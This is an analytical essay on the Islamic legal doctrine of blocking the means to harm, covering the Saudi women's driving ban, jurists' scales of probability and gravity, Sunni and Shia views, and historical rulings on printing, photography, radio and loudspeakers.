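Critics say that muftis use the doctrine too freely. Shamsuddin reports that in 2020 the mufti of Malaysia's Federal Territories forbade FaceApp, which alters photographs of faces, partly because users might imitate the opposite sex. The same mufti forbade TikTok, even for users who dress modestly, because it might weaken morals. In 2001 the Taliban blew up the giant Buddhas of Bamiyan in Afghanistan and, according to Salleh and colleagues, justified this as blocking the means to unbelief. They object that earlier Muslim conquerors had left such monuments standing, and they quote Quran 6:108, the doctrine's main proof, against the Taliban.

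Women have suffered much of the harm from this overuse. The best-known case is Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving, which ended in 2018. State-sponsored fatwas warned against women driving for more than thirty years (Alaoudh 2018, *State-Sponsored Fatwas in Saudi Arabia*). No text forbade it, so the muftis argued from its consequences. NoonPost's Arabic article *How Did the Saudi Religious Establishment Fall into the Trap of Women Driving?* (2017) collects their reasons. Abd al-Aziz ibn Baz (d. 1999), a former Grand Mufti, said that driving would lead women to unveil, mix with men and be alone with them. Salih al-Fawzan, a member of the Council of Senior Scholars, the kingdom's highest religious body, worried that a woman with her own car and key could go wherever she liked, day or night. Another cleric, Salih al-Luhaydan, claimed that driving affected women's ovaries.

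These arguments had serious weaknesses even by the doctrine's own standards. Women drove in Kuwait, Bahrain, the Emirates and Oman, so the muftis could have checked whether the predicted harms had followed there. The ban also made some of those harms more likely, because many women had to hire male drivers and sit alone in a car with them. When the ban ended, Sulayman Aba al-Khayl, another member of the Council, defended the change partly because it would reduce this kind of seclusion.

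Other muftis had reached the opposite conclusion years earlier. Jordan's General Iftaa' Department, in *Regarding Women Driving Cars* (2025), cites its July 2010 fatwas allowing women to drive. The department treats mobility as a human right protected by the sharia, and notes that women among the Prophet's Companions travelled without objection. Al Arabiya's *Women driving issue needs no fatwa* (2010) reported that the Saudi cleric Ahmed bin Baz believed the reasons for the ban no longer existed. He said the Council's fatwa belonged to the early 1990s, when the region was in turmoil over the Gulf War.

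King Salman lifted the ban by royal order on 26 September 2017. According to the order, most of the Council held that driving was permissible in origin and that the objections to it rested on blocking means to a harm that was possible, but neither certain nor of dominant probability. The English translation in iNFOnews' *Text of Saudi king's royal decree on women driving* calls the objections "baseless", which leaves out the legal reasoning. The order kept the doctrine and rejected only the claim that harm was likely enough. It also called for legal safeguards against the feared harms, a milder remedy that had always been available.

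In April 2017 the Grand Mufti, Abdulaziz Al al-Sheikh, said on television that driving could open the doors of evil to women. Five months later the Council supported the king's decision to let women drive, and no new evidence about women drivers explains the change. According to Arab News' *Letting women drive in Saudi Arabia 'does not conflict with Shariah'* (2017), the Council said that earlier opinions had concerned the benefits and harms of driving, not the act itself. This is consistent with the doctrine, but it doesn't explain why the scholars' estimate of those harms changed when the king's policy did.

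Alaoudh argues that the state told its scholars what to conclude, and notes that the Council never published the fatwa behind the order. Alaoudh has a personal stake, as the son of a prominent cleric whom the state arrested that same month, but the timing supports the argument. A prohibition that rests on a prediction is easy to reverse when circumstances change, which is normally an advantage. But if the muftis don't have to show evidence for the prediction, a government can have the prohibition reversed, or a new one issued, for any reason.

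### Proposed limits

Khaled Abou El Fadl, a law professor and a leading critic of Saudi rulings on women, questions the authority behind such fatwas. Search for Beauty's *Women in Islam* recommends his book *Speaking in God's Name* on the subject. In *Islamic Authority* (2008), he compares jurists to agents who act on God's instructions, and argues that a jurist who claims to speak for God without authorisation usurps God's authority. He cites Quran 10:59, the verse Ibn Hazm used, but the conditions he sets for jurists concern their conduct and do not rule out interpretation. Applied to blocking the means, his argument would require a mufti to separate what God has forbidden from the mufti's own guess about what will lead to it.

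Maliki theory itself limits when jurists may block the means. A guardian may buy property from the orphan in his care, although he could easily cheat the child. The Maliki jurist Ibn al-Arabi (d. 1148) explained that Malik did not block this sale because God had entrusted the matter to the guardian. God likewise trusts a divorced woman to say truthfully when her waiting period has ended, even though a lie could lead to an unlawful marriage. Ibn al-Arabi concluded that jurists should not forbid an act merely because the person God has trusted with it might abuse that trust. A critic of the driving ban could argue that women's conduct in their own cars deserves the same trust.

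Ibn al-Arabi would also block a means only if it led to something a text forbids. *The Tenth Source* notes that Maliki jurists do not keep to this restriction in their books and block the means to harm in general. The restriction would not have prevented the driving ban, since the muftis could cite texts against unrelated men and women being alone together.

Two other limits concern what people lose when a means is blocked. The Tunisian jurist Ibn Ashur (d. 1973) asked how much a community needs a means and whether it can achieve the same purpose in another way. Egypt's fatwa authority warned in 2012 that too much caution could lead people to give up acts that are permissible, recommended or even obligatory. It told muftis to weigh benefits as well as harms. Both limits would have helped Saudi women, who needed to travel and often had no good alternative to driving.

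Shamsuddin proposes that jurists measure the link between means and end statistically. They would collect representative data, check its reliability, test how strongly the act predicts the harm, and then interpret the result according to Islamic law. For the driving ban, they might have compared Saudi Arabia with countries where women drove. Such a comparison would need care, because two things can occur together without one causing the other. Even with a reliable figure, jurists would still have to decide how high the likelihood must be to justify a ban. And because the method relies on data from past cases, it offers little direct help with a harm that has never happened.

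## How likely a harm must be before it counts

The royal order that ended the Saudi driving ban described the feared harms as possible, but neither certain nor of dominant probability. Jurists use these terms, rather than numbers, to grade how likely something is. They developed the scale for questions such as whether a man has lost his ritual purity or whether a witness is telling the truth. A jurist who wants to block an act because of a predicted harm must decide how likely the harm is on this scale, how likely it must be to justify blocking the act, and whether that threshold should be lower for a catastrophe than for a nuisance.

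### The scale

Suppose a woman wonders whether her neighbour's wall will fall on her house.

| Term | Meaning | The wall |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty (*yaqin*) | No real doubt remains | It is already toppling |
| Dominant probability (*ghalabat al-zann*) | One side is so much likelier that people confidently act on it | It leans badly, and a good builder expects it to fall this winter |
| Probability (*zann*) | One side is likelier | It has cracks that more often than not bring a wall down |
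| Even doubt (*shakk*) | Neither side is likelier | Two equally good builders disagree |
| Mere conjecture (*wahm*) | The less likely side | It looks sound, but sound walls occasionally fall |

When one outcome is probable, the opposite outcome is conjecture, so if a wall will probably stand, the thought that it may fall is conjecture. Many jurists also use *zann* (probability) for dominant probability, so a writer who calls a harm "probable" may mean anything from slightly more likely than not to nearly certain.

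Jurists want certainty for the foundations of belief but accept dominant probability for most practical rulings. A judge decides a case on the word of two witnesses, who could be lying or mistaken. Someone who cannot tell where Mecca lies prays in the most likely direction. Izz al-Din ibn Abd al-Salam defended this by pointing to merchants, who travel because they expect to come home safely with a profit. Most of what people do for this life or the next rests on similar expectations, which are usually right. Ignoring them because they occasionally fail would mean giving up common benefits for fear of rare harms.

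A ruling based on probability can be corrected. Under Article 72 of the Majalla, a belief loses its effect once it proves plainly wrong, so someone who pays a debt he wrongly believed he owed can recover his money. Acting on probability is therefore safer in disputes about money than in cases where a mistake would kill someone.

### Remote harm and expected harm

Article 1203 of the code applies Article 74, which gives no weight to mere supposition. A man has a window above head height, and his neighbour wants it closed because the man could climb a ladder and look in on the women of the neighbour's house. The neighbour loses, since nothing suggests that the man will climb one. If the window were low enough to see through, Article 1202 would treat the view as a serious harm, and the man would have to screen it.

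The neighbour's fear fails for lack of evidence, and not simply because the chance is small. Article 73 covers a dying man who acknowledges a debt to one of his heirs. He may be telling the truth, but his illness gives him a reason to favour that heir, so the admission does not bind the other heirs unless they accept it. If he had made it in good health, the suspicion of favouritism would have been mere supposition. The drafters gave weight to a possibility that had some basis in the facts, without asking whether it was more likely than not. A warning about a harm that has not happened yet may likewise count as more than supposition if evidence supports it, even when the harm remains unlikely.

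Article 42 requires judges to follow what commonly happens and disregard what seldom does. Many Hanafis reasoned this way about missing travellers, whom they presumed to be alive only until the age of about ninety, because few people live longer. The maxim lets a jurist frame a general rule without providing for every exception. An exception may still have occurred, and if a traveller presumed dead comes home, he takes back whatever his heirs still have. The maxim also takes no account of how bad a rare event would be.

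Another maxim, *al-mutawaqqa' ka'l-waqi'* ("what is expected is like what has occurred"), supports acting early. A traveller who has only enough water to drink may save it and purify himself for prayer with clean earth, even if he is not thirsty yet, because his expected thirst counts as present thirst.

Jurists did not apply this maxim everywhere. Al-Suyuti phrased it as a question and listed it among the maxims on which Shafi'is gave different answers in different cases. In one case, a man swears to eat a particular loaf tomorrow, then destroys it today. He can no longer keep his oath, but on the preferred view he does not break it until tomorrow, so even a future event that is certain does not always count as present.

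Jurists who rely on expected harm also need to investigate it. In the Arabic article *Criteria for Outcomes*, al-Susuwa writes that an act loses its legality if it fails to bring the intended benefit, sacrifices a more important one or leads to a greater harm. Before reaching that conclusion, a jurist must study the time, place and circumstances and work out what the act will lead to. If "expected" means expected on such evidence, the maxim is compatible with Article 74, though it still leaves open how strong the evidence must be.

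### Al-Shatibi's four grades

Al-Shatibi gave an answer for lawful acts that lead to harm. Al-Ahidab (2026), in *Blocking Excuses in Dealing with Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, sets out his four grades with a ruling for each:

| How often the act leads to harm | Example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly | Digging a well behind a house door in the dark | Forbidden, and the digger is liable |
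| Rarely | Digging a well where people seldom fall in | Permitted |
| Predominantly | Selling weapons to an enemy at war | Forbidden |
| Often, but not predominantly | Credit sales that can disguise interest | Disputed |

Digging a well appears twice, with opposite rulings, because the two cases differ in place and darkness. A jurist must therefore know where and how someone does an act before grading it.

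Al-Shatibi permitted acts that rarely do harm because he thought no worldly benefit was entirely free of harm. For example, judges decide cases of life and property on testimony although witnesses sometimes lie, and the courts would have to close if a rare harm were enough to forbid something.

An arms dealer who sells to an enemy cannot be certain that the enemy will use the weapons. Al-Ahidab still treats the sale as if the harm were certain, because the harm is much more likely than not and because the sale helps someone else do wrong. The second reason doesn't cover accidents, so a jurist who wanted to ban a machine that was likely to malfunction would have to rely on probability alone.

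The schools disagree only about the fourth grade. In the scale's terms, al-Shafi'i upheld credit sales because a judge neither knows nor has grounds to think it probable that the parties intend usury. Al-Ahidab says jurists agree about means that certainly or predominantly lead to harm.

Abu Hanifa's ruling on grape juice complicates this agreement. He allowed people to sell it to a buyer they knew to be a winemaker. Al-Marghinani explains that the sin attaches to the juice only after it has changed into wine, whereas a fighter uses a sword just as he bought it. Abu Hanifa thought the seller's contribution was too indirect, so a harm can be practically certain and still not justify a ban.

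Credit sales are also hard to place on the jurists' scale of likelihood. Al-Ahidab describes the disputed means as those in which the two sides are equal, which would make harm as likely as not. But "often, but not predominantly" covers a much wider range. Suppose 30 credit sales in every 100 conceal interest. Any particular sale is probably honest, so the suspicion against it is conjecture, and al-Shafi'i's ruling follows easily. A Maliki judges the practice as a whole, and so considers all 30 usurious loans together.

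Al-Ahidab prefers the Maliki and Hanbali view because the purpose of blocking the means is to prevent harm in any form. As stated, this argument is too broad, since it would also rule out the well where people seldom fall in, which she permits.

Ibn Taymiyya avoids this problem by considering benefit as well as frequency. Shamsuddin reports that Ibn Taymiyya forbade means that often lead to something forbidden, or to which human nature inclines people. He also forbade means that lead to it only occasionally, unless their benefit outweighed the harm. On this view, someone could dig the less dangerous well if people needed the water but not if nobody did. A technology with little use would have to be safer than a valuable one.

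### Shamsuddin's statistical test

Shamsuddin proposes using statistics because muftis who rely on their own judgment may rule inconsistently. Jurists would collect data, check them, summarise them, analyse them, interpret the results under Islamic law, and decide whether to block the act. In the analysis, they would use correlation to measure how strongly the act is associated with the harm, regression to predict the harm from several factors, and hypothesis tests to assess particular claims.

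The article gives one imaginary example of the method. Scholars fear that a new social media platform will weaken modesty and encourage illicit relationships. Researchers survey Muslim users about how they use it and what forbidden conduct has occurred, then compare the answers with the platform's own statistics where they can. The researchers also look for features that predict misuse. The scholars can then publish guidelines, recommend restrictions on particular features, or advise Muslims to avoid the platform.

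This would improve on banning an application because its users *might* misbehave. Shamsuddin also recommends repeating the analysis as society and technology change. But the survey would be hard to carry out, because respondents would have to report their own sins, which Islamic teaching encourages them to keep private, and many would presumably say nothing. The article grades real cases without data. It gives FaceApp and TikTok a moderate likelihood of leading to harm, and shaving facial hair for workplace safety a low one, apparently because muftis forbade the applications and allowed the shaving.

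A correlation also does not tell a jurist which of al-Shatibi's grades applies. Suppose researchers study 10,000 users of the platform, half of whom exchange private messages with strangers. Of the 5,000 who do, 200 go on to form illicit relationships, compared with 50 of the 5,000 who don't. The risk is four times as high for those who message strangers, and chance would almost never produce such a gap. Yet 96 per cent of them come to no harm, so al-Shatibi might well have called the harm rare. The share harmed also depends on what the researchers count and for how long. It would be tiny if they counted messages instead of users, and perhaps much larger if they followed each user for twenty years.

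Shamsuddin asks jurists to set clear thresholds for blocking an act but does not suggest any. Al-Shatibi's grades do not supply them either. "Predominantly" suggests more than half, but no number separates "often" from "rarely".

The method has most trouble with harms that have never happened. Suppose a new type of chemical plant has run for a combined 300 years at various sites without a disaster. If the sites and years are comparable, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance of disaster at one plant is below about 1 per cent. They cannot tell from this record whether the chance is one in 200 or one in a million. The record of earlier systems may not be comparable at all for a system unlike anything before it, such as an AI that humans might lose control of. Engineers facing this problem study near misses, model how each part could fail and ask experts for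 estimates, none of which is among the six steps.

### Whether a graver harm needs less likelihood

Someone deciding whether to prevent a harm would ordinarily consider its size as well as its probability. If prevention causes a loss of *C* and the harm would cause a loss of *L*, prevention is worthwhile on average when the harm's probability *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. This threshold is 50 per cent when the loss from the harm is twice the loss from prevention, and 0.1 per cent when it is a thousand times as large. Al-Shatibi's grades depend only on *p*, so a 5 per cent chance of a minor injury and a 5 per cent chance of a massacre get the same grade.

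Some modern Sunni writers do consider the size of the harm. In the Malay article *Al-Dharā'iʿ dalam Ijtihad Menurut Al-Qarāfiyy dan Al-Shāṭibiyy*, Abdul Majid (2023) says that the link between means and harm can be strong enough to justify a ban either because the harm happens many times or because the danger is very high. Abdul Majid measures danger by the usual ranking of protected interests, from religion down to property, and by the number of people affected, and considers intended harm more dangerous than unintended harm.

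One of the article's examples is a farmer who sprays poison on fruit and vegetables to kill insects. The farmer means no harm, and nobody who eats the food does anything wrong. Abdul Majid would still forbid the spraying if the poison is expected to kill people, and would otherwise permit it. This extends blocking the means to accidents, in which the harm comes from nature and not from another person's sin. But the article also says that a bare expectation is not enough, and does not explain how far the danger of death lowers the likelihood required.

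Shamsuddin credits nearly the same idea to al-Burhani, who held that either the number of harms or the danger of the result can make the link strong. Abdul Majid takes the three parts of the doctrine from al-Burhani's book, so the two articles probably repeat one modern scholar's view. Neither article cites a classical Sunni jurist who made that view a general rule.

Classical Sunni works contain some cases in which the gravity of a harm affects how likely it must be to count. Al-Nawawi discussed pilgrims who could reach Mecca only by sea. They had to go if a safe crossing was more likely than drowning, and were forbidden to go if drowning was more likely. When the chances were equal, he preferred the view that the voyage was still forbidden, because lives were at stake. That threshold is lower than the predominant likelihood of harm that al-Shatibi required to forbid arms sales, but it is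 still far higher than one in a thousand.

In criminal law, judges must drop the fixed penalties, such as amputation for theft, when there is real doubt, although they may still order the accused to return the goods. Because a wrongful amputation is so serious, it takes a smaller chance of error to rule out the punishment than to rule out an order to return the goods.

Al-Ghazali came closest to the general idea that an uncertain warning of grave harm can justify precaution, in a work on the religious life. Suppose a man leaves his food and a stranger tells him that a snake has put venom in it. The man will not eat, even though the stranger may be lying, because he would lose only a meal if the warning were false and would save his life if it were true. Al-Ghazali used this example to persuade people unsure of the afterlife to prepare for it. He was not writing a rule for judges, and the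 man who skips his meal imposes no loss on anyone else.

Al-Ghazali was much stricter when prevention itself did grave harm. In his case of the captives used as a shield, an enemy army threatens to destroy the Muslims, and he let the defenders shoot through the captives only if that danger was certain or very nearly so. The threatened harm was about as large as he could imagine, but he did not accept a small chance of it as a reason to kill innocent people. *C* in the formula above is also very large here, so his two examples are consistent. Together they suggest that a grave harm can justify mild precautions at a much lower probability than it would need to justify terrible ones.

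### The Shia duty to repel probable harm

Shia scholars discuss the same problem under a principle of reason, the duty to repel probable harm (*daf' al-darar al-muhtamal*). Theologians used it to explain why a person who doubts God's existence must investigate. If God exists and punishes, ignoring the question would be reckless.

Legal theorists then asked what the duty meant for someone who suspects that an act is forbidden but has searched the texts and found no proof. Their stock example was smoking tobacco. The argument for abstaining goes as follows:

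1. God may have forbidden smoking.
2. If so, God may punish smokers.
3. Reason obliges people to avoid a probable punishment.
4. People must therefore not smoke.

Most theorists rejected the second premise because it would be wrong for God to punish people for breaking a rule that never reached them. Saadi (2024), in *An Analysis of the Coherence of the 'Right to Obedience' Theory*, says al-Sadr's theory opposed this principle of no punishment without notice. If the principle holds, the smoker has no punishment to fear, and the duty to repel probable harm does not apply. Nor can a defender of the argument count the duty itself as the notice that makes punishment possible, because the duty begins only when punishment is already possible.

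Lack of notice removes blame but not physical danger, since a bottle without a label can still contain poison. The theorist Muhammad Kazim Khurasani (d. 1911) considered worldly harms separately and denied that people must always avoid them, even when they are certain. Reason allows people to accept some harms for a good purpose, as patients do when they agree to a painful operation. His reply is convincing for risks people choose for themselves, but it gives much less support for exposing others to them.

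Shia theorists also distinguish how probable an outcome is from how serious it would be, a distinction al-Shatibi's grades lack. Suppose a hunter sees something move in the bushes. It is probably a deer, but it may be a child. Although the probability of a child is low, the hunter must not shoot, because a mistake could kill the child. If the only risk were wasting an arrow, the same probability would not matter.

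Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr (d. 1980), an Iraqi jurist, used probability and stakes to explain the general rules God gives people to follow when they do not know his actual ruling. Any such rule will sometimes make them avoid what he permits or do what he forbids. God may base the rule on the strength of a probability, as when he tells people to accept a trustworthy person's report on any subject because such reports are usually true. Or he may base it on what is at stake, as when he demands caution wherever a life may be lost. Some rules combine the two.

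Al-Sadr also rejected the majority's starting point. He thought they had treated God like a human master, who can fairly punish servants only for disobeying orders they have received. In his view, God created people and so has a far greater right to their obedience, which covers even commands he may have given. People must therefore obey a suspected command unless God has allowed them to ignore it. *The Right of Obedience and a Reply to Some Criticisms of It* (Javan and Emam, 2017–18, in Persian) compares this view with that of Muhammad Muhaqqiq Damad, who also held that reason requires precaution when a command is uncertain. It describes both men as departing from the usual opinion.

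The practical difference is smaller than it sounds. In a well-known hadith, the Prophet says that God has lifted from his community the burden of what they do not know. Al-Sadr accepted texts of this kind as God's permission to ignore an unproved prohibition, so he too would allow the smoker to smoke. The disagreement matters when it is unclear whether the permission covers a case, because the majority then presume freedom to act, while al-Sadr requires precaution.

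Al-Sadr was writing about uncertain commands, so applying his theory to a dangerous technology extends it. A regulator would have to argue that God may have forbidden exposing a whole population to a small chance of destruction, and that the texts excusing ignorance do not cover people who know about the danger. The gravity of the possible harm would support the regulator, since al-Sadr thought it could justify a rule of caution where lives were at stake.

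A regulator who considered only that weight could never dismiss a risk as too unlikely, because anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Shia theorists partly avoid this through *itmi'nan*, a confidence so strong that reasonable people ignore the remaining chance of error. People board ferries, for example, although ferries occasionally sink. But how large a chance people may reasonably ignore also seems to depend on how bad the harm would be. Someone who would leave an umbrella at home despite a one in 1,000 chance of rain would not send a train over a bridge that had the same chance of collapsing.

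## Rulings on printing, photography, radio and loudspeakers

According to a popular account, Muslim jurists banned the printing press, the camera and the radio, and later accepted all three. If that were true, jurists would have good reason to distrust their own predictions about AI, even if they graded the likelihood of harm carefully.

Most objections to these technologies did not depend on predictions. Some jurists said that a text already forbade the practice, as many still say of pictures of people and animals. Others asked whether an act of worship was valid if it involved a device. Only objections based on blocking the means require predicting what a lawful act will lead to, and such a prediction may be wrong.

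### Printing

The most famous of these bans may never have happened. The usual story is that Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in the 1480s and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers adopted in the nineteenth century and later historians repeated as fact. Schwartz argues that the surviving sources do not support a ban, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). In her view, European scholars thought the Ottomans inadequate and wanted to explain why they did not print.

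Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes the Habsburg ambassador Busbecq, who wrote that the Ottomans would not print because they thought their scriptures "would no longer be scriptures if they were printed". Busbecq added that they refused to put up public clocks, which might weaken the authority of the muezzins who call Muslims to prayer. This is an outsider's report, not a fatwa. If it is accurate, the objection to printing concerned what makes a text sacred and had little to do with any harm a press might cause. Pearse also reports the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that one early reference to a ban concerned only non-Muslims who printed in the language of their Muslim rulers.

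The best-documented ruling allowed printing. In the 1720s Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born official, sought permission to print books for Muslim readers in Istanbul. The chief mufti, Abdullah Efendi, approved, reasoning that a press could quickly make many copies and so make books cheap. He wanted learned proofreaders to check the text. Sultan Ahmed III issued a decree in 1727 that listed as many as ten benefits of printing, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. The permission covered works such as dictionaries and books on logic and astronomy, but excluded the Quran and its commentaries, hadith, theology and law.

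This exclusion comes closer to blocking the means than any other ruling on these technologies. Copying a religious book is a good deed, but a press repeats a mistake in every copy. This was presumably one reason for the exclusion, though the sultan may also have wanted to protect scribes' incomes or avoid offending the pious. But the chief mufti allowed the press from the start and dealt with the danger of errors by requiring proofreaders. Ottoman presses began to print religious books in the nineteenth century.

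Permission to print had little effect. Müteferrika printed from 1729 to 1742, and Ayalon dates the real beginning of printing in Turkish and Arabic to the nineteenth century. A fatwa and a decree in favour of printing did not create an industry, so it is hard to blame a ban for the lack of one before then.

### Photography

The religious objection to pictures is much better documented. In *The Legal Status of Pictures and Photography*, the Pakistani jurist Muhammad Taqi Usmani collects fourteen hadith against them. In one, God tells picture-makers on the Day of Resurrection to bring their creations to life. Most jurists conclude that drawing or carving people or animals is forbidden because it imitates God's creation, but that pictures of trees are harmless. Maliki jurists agree about statues, but most only discourage flat pictures, and some allow them.

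On the majority view, making such a picture is wrong in itself, so evidence that pictures do no harm could not lift the prohibition. Some writers have instead treated the prohibition as a precaution. They say the Prophet forbade pictures because Arabs had only recently given up idols, and that the rule lapsed once they were secure in worshipping one God. This view has some support from a hadith about a church in Ethiopia, in which the Prophet condemned people who built places of worship over the graves of righteous men and put images in them.

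Ibn Daqiq al-Id rejected this argument some seven centuries ago. He wrote that the hadith forbid pictures because they imitate God's creation, and that this reason applies in every period. Usmani adds that the Companions still refused to enter houses with pictures after the Prophet's death. The majority's reading of the texts is therefore stronger. If the minority were right, the ban on pictures would be an early example of a precaution that ended once the danger had passed.

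The camera raised the narrower question of whether taking a photograph counts as making a picture. In his Arabic treatise *The Satisfying Answer on the Permissibility of Photography*, Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i (d. 1935), a Mufti of Egypt, argued that it does not. In Usmani's summary, a forbidden picture creates an image that did not exist before, whereas a camera only captures a shadow.

Usmani quotes several scholars who disagreed, for different reasons. Mustafa al-Hamami compared the photographer to someone who sets a lion on people and then says the lion killed them. Nasir al-Din al-Albani pointed to the human effort of building the camera, aiming it and developing the film. He also mocked the consequence that a man could hang up a photograph of a person but not a drawing. Muhammad Ali al-Sabuni conceded that no clear text covers photography and that it does not imitate God's creation,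 yet he still classed it as picture-making and allowed it only in cases of necessity. His position is the hardest to defend, since he gives up both the text and the reason for the prohibition and relies only on the word "picture".

Said Ramadan al-Buti refused to distinguish between kinds of picture "out of precaution" (*ihtiyat*), which means taking the course that is safe on every reading of one's duty. He was worried about disobeying a hadith and did not predict that cameras would hurt anyone. His ruling is therefore a poor precedent for precaution against dangerous technology, although it uses the same word.

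Usmani sides with the critics, arguing that a change of tool does not change a ruling. A murderer is equally guilty whether he uses a knife or a gun. Yet Usmani allows photographs for passports, visas and identity cards, citing old precedents. Al-Shaybani let a man who needed a weapon use one with an image on it, and the Hanafi jurist al-Sarakhsi noted that Muslims traded with foreign coins showing crowned kings.

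Usmani had no doubt that television's usual content, with its nudity and indecency, made watching it unlawful, but he was unsure whether a decent broadcast contained any pictures at all. He reasoned that a live image is never fixed on the screen and a videotape stores only electrical signals, so what viewers see seemed to him more like a shadow than a picture. If he is right, a photograph that exists only on a phone might also fall outside the prohibition. He based his view of broadcasts on what counts as a picture and did not reassess the harm that pictures do.

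Saudi scholars were slow to accept photography. Abu Sulayman, in the Arabic article *The Foundations of the Legal Ruling on Images and Sculpture*, describes organising a conference on the media in Riyadh in 1976, when scholars had no settled approach and some treated images almost as a matter of creed. A fatwa in Al-Salafiyyah's *Ruling on painting, drawing, sculpture, photography* rejects all image-making, whether by hand or not. Others made an exception for necessity. Saudi Gazette's *Are selfies permissible in Islam?* reports that a scholar who was asked about taking a selfie with a cat answered on television that photography was not permissible "except when necessary".

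Scholars still disagree about photography, and SeekersGuidance's *What Is the Ruling on Photography in Islam?* sets out both views. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, in *What is the Islamic ruling on photography and drawing humans?*, lets Muslims follow any scholarly opinion on drawing people, but forbids them to paint or photograph nudity. The Indian seminary at Deoband has hardly softened its position. Critical Muslim's *The Deobandi Fatwas* describes how the seminary answered an engineering student who hoped to become a photographer. Deoband called photography "unlawful and a sin" except for identity cards and passports, and its vice-chancellor told the student to look for an engineering job.

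### Telegraph and radio

Ramadan begins when someone sees the new crescent moon, and jurists had long disagreed about sightings. Once the telegraph could carry a report across a country in minutes, they had to decide quickly whether to rely on it. Fazal, drawing on the historian Junaid Quadri, describes a treatise that al-Muti'i wrote on the subject when he headed the sharia court in Alexandria. The issue was the quality of the evidence, because jurists were used to hearing witnesses in person and a telegram reached a judge through clerks he had never met. A mistake could make people fast or feast on the wrong day, but they could make up a missed fast later.

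The telegraph was one of the grievances in the Ikhwan revolt in Arabia. The Ikhwan were tribal fighters who had helped Ibn Saud, the future king of Saudi Arabia, conquer much of the peninsula. By 1926, according to OnWar, they were criticizing him for introducing telephones, cars and the telegraph, and for sending his son to Egypt. He put their complaints to the religious scholars, who in 1927 declined to rule on the telegraph because they did not know what it really was and had found no earlier opinion about it.

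The scholars suspended judgment, which left Ibn Saud free to go ahead. A British file in the Qatar Digital Library covers his wish for wireless stations from 1926 to 1929. In January 1931, Press Association's *Wireless in the East* reported that he had ordered fifteen stations and four lorry-mounted sets from the Marconi company so that he could contact Mecca and Riyadh from the desert.

In *When the Radio and TV were Introduced to the Saudi Society*, the preacher Yasir Qadhi tells an unreliable story about the arrival of radio in Saudi Arabia, which he heard from his teachers, who had heard it from theirs. In his telling, nearly all the scholars declared radio forbidden, some thought it was magic because they could hear a man speaking in London, and a few went to the transmission towers and recited the Quran to destroy the radio waves. If this happened, the scholars were applying the direct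 prohibition on sorcery to a device they had misunderstood. They would have needed an explanation of how radio worked, not data on its social effects. According to Saudipedia's *Saudi Radio* (2026), official broadcasting began in 1949, and one of today's stations is devoted to the Quran.

After radio was accepted, its use in worship remained an open question. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy passed a separate resolution on praying behind a telephone, radio or television, and listed that resolution among its earlier decisions when it ruled on AI.

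### Loudspeakers

Muhammad Shafi, a Deobandi mufti and Usmani's father, first held that if an imam used a loudspeaker, the prayer of the people following him was invalid. He later held that mosques should avoid loudspeakers in prayer but that using one did not invalidate the prayer. Mian (2017), in *Troubling Technology*, studies the treatise in which Shafi explained why he changed his mind.

Part of the debate was about whether a loudspeaker merely strengthens the imam's voice, in which case the congregation is still following him, or produces a new sound. If the sound is new, worshippers may be taking their cues from a machine, and Hanafis hold that taking direction from outside the prayer can invalidate the prayer. Mian argues that Shafi changed his ruling through the Hanafi school's own way of reasoning from cases, not because scientists had explained the sound to him or because large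 congregations needed to hear. On any of these explanations, Shafi was revising a view about ritual, not admitting that he had exaggerated a danger.

Loudspeakers later caused harm through noise. In July 2018 the fatwa committee of Perlis, a Malaysian state, stopped mosques from using external loudspeakers for most purposes other than the call to prayer. Mufti Perlis' *The Ruling On Loud Recitations Other Than The Azan That Disturb Others?* supports this by citing the Hanbali scholar Ibn al-Jawzi (d. 1201), who condemned people for reciting from minarets at night and keeping others awake. Moazzam and Gardazi (2023), in *The Use of Laud Speakers in Pakistani Mosques*, also treat loudspeakers as a source of noise pollution. Perlis thus restricted loudspeakers after mosques had adopted them and neighbours had begun to suffer from the noise, rather than blocking them first and relenting later.

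### Whether the record discredits caution

These cases provide little evidence of how well jurists predict harm. A jurist who was wrong about whether a photograph is a picture might still be a good judge of danger. The only clear restriction that probably rested on a predicted harm was the exclusion of religious books from Müteferrika's press. The Saudi driving ban is much better evidence against cautious muftis, because it rested on predictions of harm.

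The famous cases are also a biased sample. *Gramophones, Cell Phones and the Qur'an*, a conference paper on Salafi fatwas, reports that Muslims considered most foreign products irrelevant to religion. Gramophones became controversial only when people began to play recordings of the Quran on them. Suppose 200 new products reached a country and jurists objected to ten. A history of only those ten would suggest that jurists always object, though they objected to just 5 per cent of the products. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's resolution on AI is more like the uncontroversial cases, since it made permission the default.

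People also remember failed warnings more easily than successful ones, because when a restriction prevents a harm, there is no accident to remember. A warning about a harm that never came makes a good anecdote, like the story of the scholars reciting under the towers. Schwartz's work on the printing ban suggests that some anecdotes survive mainly because they confirm what people already believe about the Ottomans.

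A change of ruling does not prove that the original fear was baseless, because people may accept a technology while tolerating its harms. States required photographs for passports, and Ibn Saud wanted his wireless stations whether or not the Ikhwan approved. Usmani's complaint about indecent television came true by his own standards, but television spread anyway because most viewers did not share those standards or cared more about what else it offered.

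These restrictions were reversible. Shafi could revise his fatwa, and a sultan could let printers produce more kinds of book. This favours restricting first, because it leaves the choice open, but the delay still does harm, since a cheap law book a century later did not help a student who could not afford a handwritten one in 1730.

Mistaken permissions were usually reversible too. A Muslim can repeat an invalid prayer, a printer can correct a page, and a mosque can turn off a loudspeaker. When mistaken permissions and mistaken prohibitions are both easy to correct, a habit of caution that is usually wrong will probably do more harm than good.

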